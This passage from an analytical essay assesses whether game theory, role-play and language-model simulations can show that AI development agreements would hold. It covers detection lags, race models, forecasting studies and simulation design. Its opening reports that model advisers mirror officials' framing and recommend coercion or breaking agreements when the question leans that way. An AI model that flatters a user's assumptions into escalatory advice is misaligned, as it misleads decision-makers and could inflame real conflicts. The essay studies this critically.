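The advice may also repeat the assumptions in the question. An official who writes that a rival is about to use coercion may get a more aggressive recommendation, as in the Greenland games. An official who asks how to get the most out of an agreement may be told how to profit by breaking it at the end. In chicken, an official who writes confidently that the other side will back down could lead the model to recommend the move that causes a collision. Governments already caught in Jervis's security dilemma would be better off with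 no adviser than with one that amplifies their fears.

These simulations probably overstate the danger in one way, because the model's choice takes effect immediately, whereas an official advised by a model can ignore the advice, ask for the opposing case or consult colleagues. None of the experiments measures how often officials would do so. They might accept a fluent recommendation because they are in a hurry, or reject a good one because they distrust the technology.

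A government could reduce the risk by asking several models each question in several ways before acting on an answer. A recommendation to abandon an agreement would deserve little weight if it disappeared when the rival's name or the order of the options changed. The government would have to repeat these checks as models change. *GT-HarmBench* could not test whether Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro would give the same answers again, because their providers withdrew them before its repeat runs.

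## What models and simulations can and cannot show

An adviser who tells a government that a model shows an AI agreement would work might mean that the parties could keep the agreement, that faster detection would make them more likely to keep it, that one draft of the treaty is better than another, or that the agreement has a 70% chance of lasting ten years. A government would act very differently if it believed the 70% figure, and no existing model or simulation can support a claim like that.

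### What each claim needs

A researcher can show that an outcome is possible with only consistent assumptions and a correct derivation. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that care only about profit can pace each other without a government, which refutes the claim that selfish firms must always race. But theorists can show that many outcomes are possible. *Is Game Theory in Trouble?* (2007), a post on an economics blog, gives a general result about economic competition. For any feasible outcome consistent with each party's self-interest, a theorist can choose a set of available strategies that makes it an equilibrium, often the only one. An equilibrium with restraint is therefore weak evidence that real developers would hold back, until someone shows that they have roughly the choices in the model.

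Showing that one factor makes an agreement more or less likely to hold requires a comparison in which only that factor changes. The effect should also persist across plausible values of the other factors. A longer detection lag makes cheating more attractive in the repeated game, the model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, and the model by Fudenberg and Koh. These matching results are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three models assume that fear of retaliation keeps the parties from cheating. Results differ on the effect of adding developers, which usually increases danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues but reduces it in Polborn's examples.

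Governments can rarely change one factor without affecting others. Inspectors who help detect violations sooner may also learn where to aim missiles, and in Coe and Vaynman's model this is how better monitoring can make an agreement fail.

The most useful claim that a simulation could realistically support is that one treaty design works better than another. A researcher can compare two designs without knowing how likely either is to succeed, because many errors in the model affect both alike. But the researcher has to test both designs on the same parties in the same conditions, and has to decide what counts as better, since a design that fails less often may fail more disastrously. The parties also need a chance to adapt. A cap on training runs, for example, will look more effective than it is in a simulation where nobody can split a run between two countries.

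Estimating the probability that an agreement will hold requires either a full set of probabilities for the model or a method with a track record. The first means putting a probability on every number in the model, on how those numbers vary together, and on the model having left out nothing important. The second means, for example, that the method has given many comparable agreements an 80% chance of holding, and about 80% of them have held. Nobody has either for AI, because no agreement has yet imposed an outside limit on what a developer may train.

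A short track record would be weak evidence that a method's forecasts are accurate. Suppose a method gives each of ten agreements an 80% chance of holding, and eight of them hold. If the true chance were only 60%, eight or more would still hold about one time in six.

An expert can still offer a personal estimate, and a government deciding whether to sign an agreement will need one, but the expert should present it as a judgement. This is easy to forget because simulations produce percentages. In Chupilkin's basic game, 65% of the 80 runs ended in war. Ten thousand runs would make that figure more precise, but it would still only describe how four language models responded to one prompt.

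### One formula, opposite verdicts

A small amount of uncertainty can change the conclusion about whether an agreement between two parties is self-enforcing. The agreement holds if δᵏ is at least as large as a threshold, where δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, k is the number of periods it takes to detect cheating, and the threshold rises with the temptation to cheat.

Suppose experts agree only that δ is between 0.85 and 0.95, the lag is between 3 and 9 periods, and the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6. These ranges are fairly narrow. If a party discounted the future only because AGI might end the game, the range for δ would put the chance of AGI arriving at 5% to 15% per period, and in practice experts disagree by more than that. The table gives δᵏ.

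| | Lag of 3 | Lag of 6 | Lag of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.85** | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| **δ = 0.90** | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| **δ = 0.95** | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The agreement holds in five of the nine cases even if the threshold is 0.6, and it fails in three even if the threshold is 0.4. In the middle case, whether the agreement holds depends on the threshold.

The agreement holds at every threshold in five of the table's nine cases, but this isn't a five-in-nine chance of success, because the share depends on which cases the table includes. Adding columns for lags of 12 and 15 periods would lower it from 56% to 33% without any change in the parties. Drawing thousands of values at random doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which values are likely.

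The table supports the claim about detection, since a shorter lag raises δᵏ in every row. It can also help compare treaty designs. Suppose one draft treaty adds inspectors who cut the lag by two periods, while another doesn't change the lag but shares technology, which raises each party's payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 3⅓. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for racing alone and 1 for joint racing), sharing lowers the threshold that δᵏ must meet from 0.5 to 0.42.

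At δ = 0.85, the treaty with inspectors can tolerate an original lag of up to six periods, and the treaty with shared technology can tolerate up to five. At δ = 0.95, the limits rise to 15 and 17 periods, respectively. Inspectors are the better choice if δ is below about 0.91, and sharing is better above that. Negotiators could therefore choose between the drafts without knowing the lag, but they would need a good estimate of δ, which measures how much the parties care about the future.

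Governments could measure one of these numbers, the lag, by staging a mock breach in a data centre and timing the response. Another, the temptation to cheat, is much harder to measure because, as Jervis pointed out, a state that wants cooperation has a motive to understate how tempted it is.

### When two sound models disagree

The choice of model can matter as much as the numbers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, requiring two leading developers to show each other their unreleased models can raise the chance of disaster from 33% to 42% (with enmity at 1 and μ at 2). Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the illustrative profit figures used earlier and a hazard of 12% a year, two firms can pace each other only if hidden progress comes to light within about eight months. The same requirement would therefore make pacing possible if it cut the lag from a year to six months.

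The two papers model different situations, and neither is mistaken. In the older model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other.

The developers also learn different things in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rival is, and therefore whether the race is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know that they start level, and later learn whether their rival has kept to the agreed pace.

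The two results support different kinds of claims. Armstrong and colleagues calculate how dangerous the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh find the conditions under which a safe outcome exists. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that with any lag, however short, joint racing is an equilibrium too, so openness in their model makes pacing possible but not certain.

Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. In another footnote, they say their model could be refined by treating the race as a process that unfolds over time, but judge that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". It wasn't enough to assess the effects of openness, because openness can help once the parties can respond to each other.

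Which model fits better depends on how much of the race is left. Developers have time to respond to each other if they will make many more decisions before anyone builds AGI, but not if only one decision remains. Pacing keeps developers level, and in the older model, two level teams take no precautions at all. A pacing agreement that broke down just before anyone built AGI could therefore leave developers in the most dangerous position in that model.

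Evaluators might avoid some of the danger by reporting only whether a developer has kept to the agreed pace, without revealing how capable its models are. Neither paper examines this option.

### How well role-play and game theory have forecast conflicts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested whether role-play or game theory could predict how real conflicts ended. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), he gave participants descriptions of six past disputes, most of them disguised, and a short list of possible decisions for each, including the one the real parties had made.

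Some students picked the decision they thought most likely. Others each received a role and negotiated with students playing the other parties to the dispute, usually for an hour or less. The decision they reached counted as their forecast. Green also wrote to game theorists at 558 addresses, and 21 of them sent forecasts. The role-plays were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the students who used only their judgement 28%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

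The game theorists were more accurate than the role-players in only one dispute, about a drug company's board, in which the opposing side took no part. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), J. Scott Armstrong, who worked with Green and is not the Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*, excludes this dispute, which lowers the game theorists' accuracy to 28%, compared with 61% for the role-players. He also argues that the study's design favoured game theory.

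Other commentators suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others, so Green added three disputes of the types that game theorists had tried to predict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the results for eight conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
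|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's supermarket deal | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
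| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

These results differed from the predictions of 77 academics, students and practitioners, whose median guesses for accuracy were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. Neither experience nor more time on the task improved the game theorists' forecasts. Role-play did even better when Green pooled the runs. The decision that the groups reached most often matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast.

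The water dispute is the only one between states. In 1975, Syria was filling the reservoir behind a dam on the Euphrates, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries massed troops on the border. Nine of ten student groups correctly chose the option in which Syria released more water, as did six of eight game theorists. These results are encouraging for crisis simulation, but about half of the students who merely guessed were also right.

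These figures warrant caution. Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges. Much of the role-play data in the first study came from Armstrong's earlier experiments, so the two men's results are not independent. Green also compiled most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended, when he knew which outcomes to include. People forecasting a live negotiation would not have a list known to contain the right answer.

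The studies are also a better test of game theorists than of game theory. The theorists spent about 40 minutes on each of the original conflicts, and Green found no sign that they built formal models. Students gave the written explanations an average of 2.2 out of 10 for how far they applied game theory. Green also wrote to 474 addresses, mostly of game theorists, asking for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts, and received no substantial evidence. Steven Brams replied that his predictions about Northern Ireland had "for the most part been borne out by events", but he was judging his own predictions.

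For an AI treaty, the bigger limitation is that Green's participants forecast a single decision, not whether two governments would still be complying with an agreement five years later. The role-plays also had no dice, scores or victory rules, and the players were people, so the role-plays' record doesn't automatically carry over to a game such as Intelligence Rising or to language models.

### Environmental treaties as a test

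There has been more time to test the models of treaties with many members, because governments have signed environmental agreements for decades. Yet there seems to be no treaty-by-treaty study of whether the models predicted who joined and who complied.

The evidence from individual treaties is mixed. The American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol fits Barrett's prediction that states will be tempted to stay out when restraint is expensive. The Montreal Protocol's universal membership does not fit the simple version of his model. Versions with trade penalties and minimum-participation clauses can explain it, but an explanation found after the event is much weaker evidence than a forecast. In the ten-party example, coalitions of four, eight or ten could be stable depending on the theorist's assumptions, so some version of the model would have fitted most results.

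The closest thing to a direct test is a laboratory experiment by Keser and Gardner (1999), which Green describes. Students shared a common resource, as countries share a fishery or the atmosphere. The students knew game theory, and the researchers expected the set-up to favour the equilibrium prediction, but the prediction failed. Keser and Gardner called policies based on such predictions "suspect".

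### Why theorists build models anyway

Many game theorists would say that these tests don't measure what game theory is for. Green quotes Robert Wilson of Stanford University as saying that game theory gives no specific answer to any specific situation, only "the things to take into account". Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Shubik wrote in 1975 that it is hard to capture "the subtleties of a family quarrel or an international treaty bargaining session".

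Others do want models to predict, but object to how critics test them. Roth, Erev and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, point out that enough data will reject almost any general theory, even a useful one. They drew games at random and asked "how good an approximation does a theory provide on average", rather than looking for a case in which the theory fails. This standard seems fair, but they tested only games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and nobody can draw AI races at random.

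*Relevancy Is Robust Prediction, Not Alleged Realism* defends simple assumptions by arguing that scientists should judge theories by accuracy and robustness, whether or not they look realistic. It gives the example of a theory that people are broccoli, which correctly predicts that they die but wrongly predicts that they live for two years. This argument answers critics who object to race models because they are simple. However, race models haven't met the paper's standard, since nobody has compared their predictions with a finished race.

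I find Wilson's defence the most convincing for AI agreements. A negotiator can use the condition on δᵏ without accepting any probability estimate. If an agreement fails when a breach stays hidden for more than six periods, the negotiator knows to ask how long a breach would stay hidden and who could shorten that time. The formula also makes disagreements easier to settle, because two advisers who reach opposite conclusions can identify the number they disagree about. But a model may leave out relevant factors, as the simple coalition model left out trade penalties.

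### What would make a simulation more credible

Researchers could publish their predictions, rules and prompts before running a simulation. Adl and Williams do part of this in their Greenland study. They state five hypotheses before presenting the model and treat their comparisons between English, Danish and Mandarin prompts as exploratory. However, a reader of a finished paper can't tell whether its authors chose the hypotheses before seeing the data. The hypotheses are also about how language models play a game, so confirming them wouldn't show that the United States or Denmark would behave the same way.

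Predictions about real events would be more informative. Under the White House Accord, for example, six companies are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Researchers could simulate the companies and publish forecasts of which will meet the deadline. Six results would prove little, but dozens of forecasts about deadlines, export rules and rounds of talks would start to build a track record.

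Simulations with language models also need human comparison groups. Solopova and colleagues included a group of students and found that the six models agreed slightly more with each other than with the students. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 when the students were included. Models and students agreed most about a wildfire in the United States and least about rivalry in the Arctic, which is discouraging because an AI treaty has more in common with the Arctic case.

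A better study would have several groups of people play each role, to show how often people agree. It would also use conflicts whose outcomes are known, so that researchers could see whether the people or the models came closer to what happened, instead of treating the students' choices as the right answer.

Researchers could run blind trials using past arms control treaties, both those that held and those that broke down. They could follow Green, who changed the names in most of his conflicts and left out answers from anyone who correctly identified the conflict. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should write the descriptions from documents of the time and list the possible results.

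Blind trials are harder to run with language models, because their training data probably covered every well-known treaty and they might recognise one under false names. Researchers could use obscure agreements, or ones that succeeded or failed after the model's training ended. They could also change an important fact, such as by removing the inspections that a treaty relied on. If the model still forecasts success, its forecast may be based on training data about the real treaty instead of the description.

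Finally, researchers should vary the victory rule, the payoffs, the wording and the language model, choose those variations before seeing which ones give a clear result, and report the results for every set of rules they tried. An average can hide large differences between models. Chupilkin's 65% included one model that never went to war and another that did so in 95% of games. By contrast, Adl and Williams found that talk of coercion led to escalation in all eight models.

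Suppose a draft treaty holds in nearly every simulation run when both sides can win, and fails in nearly every run when only one can. Reporting that it holds half the time would be accurate but almost useless. Negotiators would learn more from the two separate results, because they would know to work on what the loser gets before arguing about the number of inspectors.
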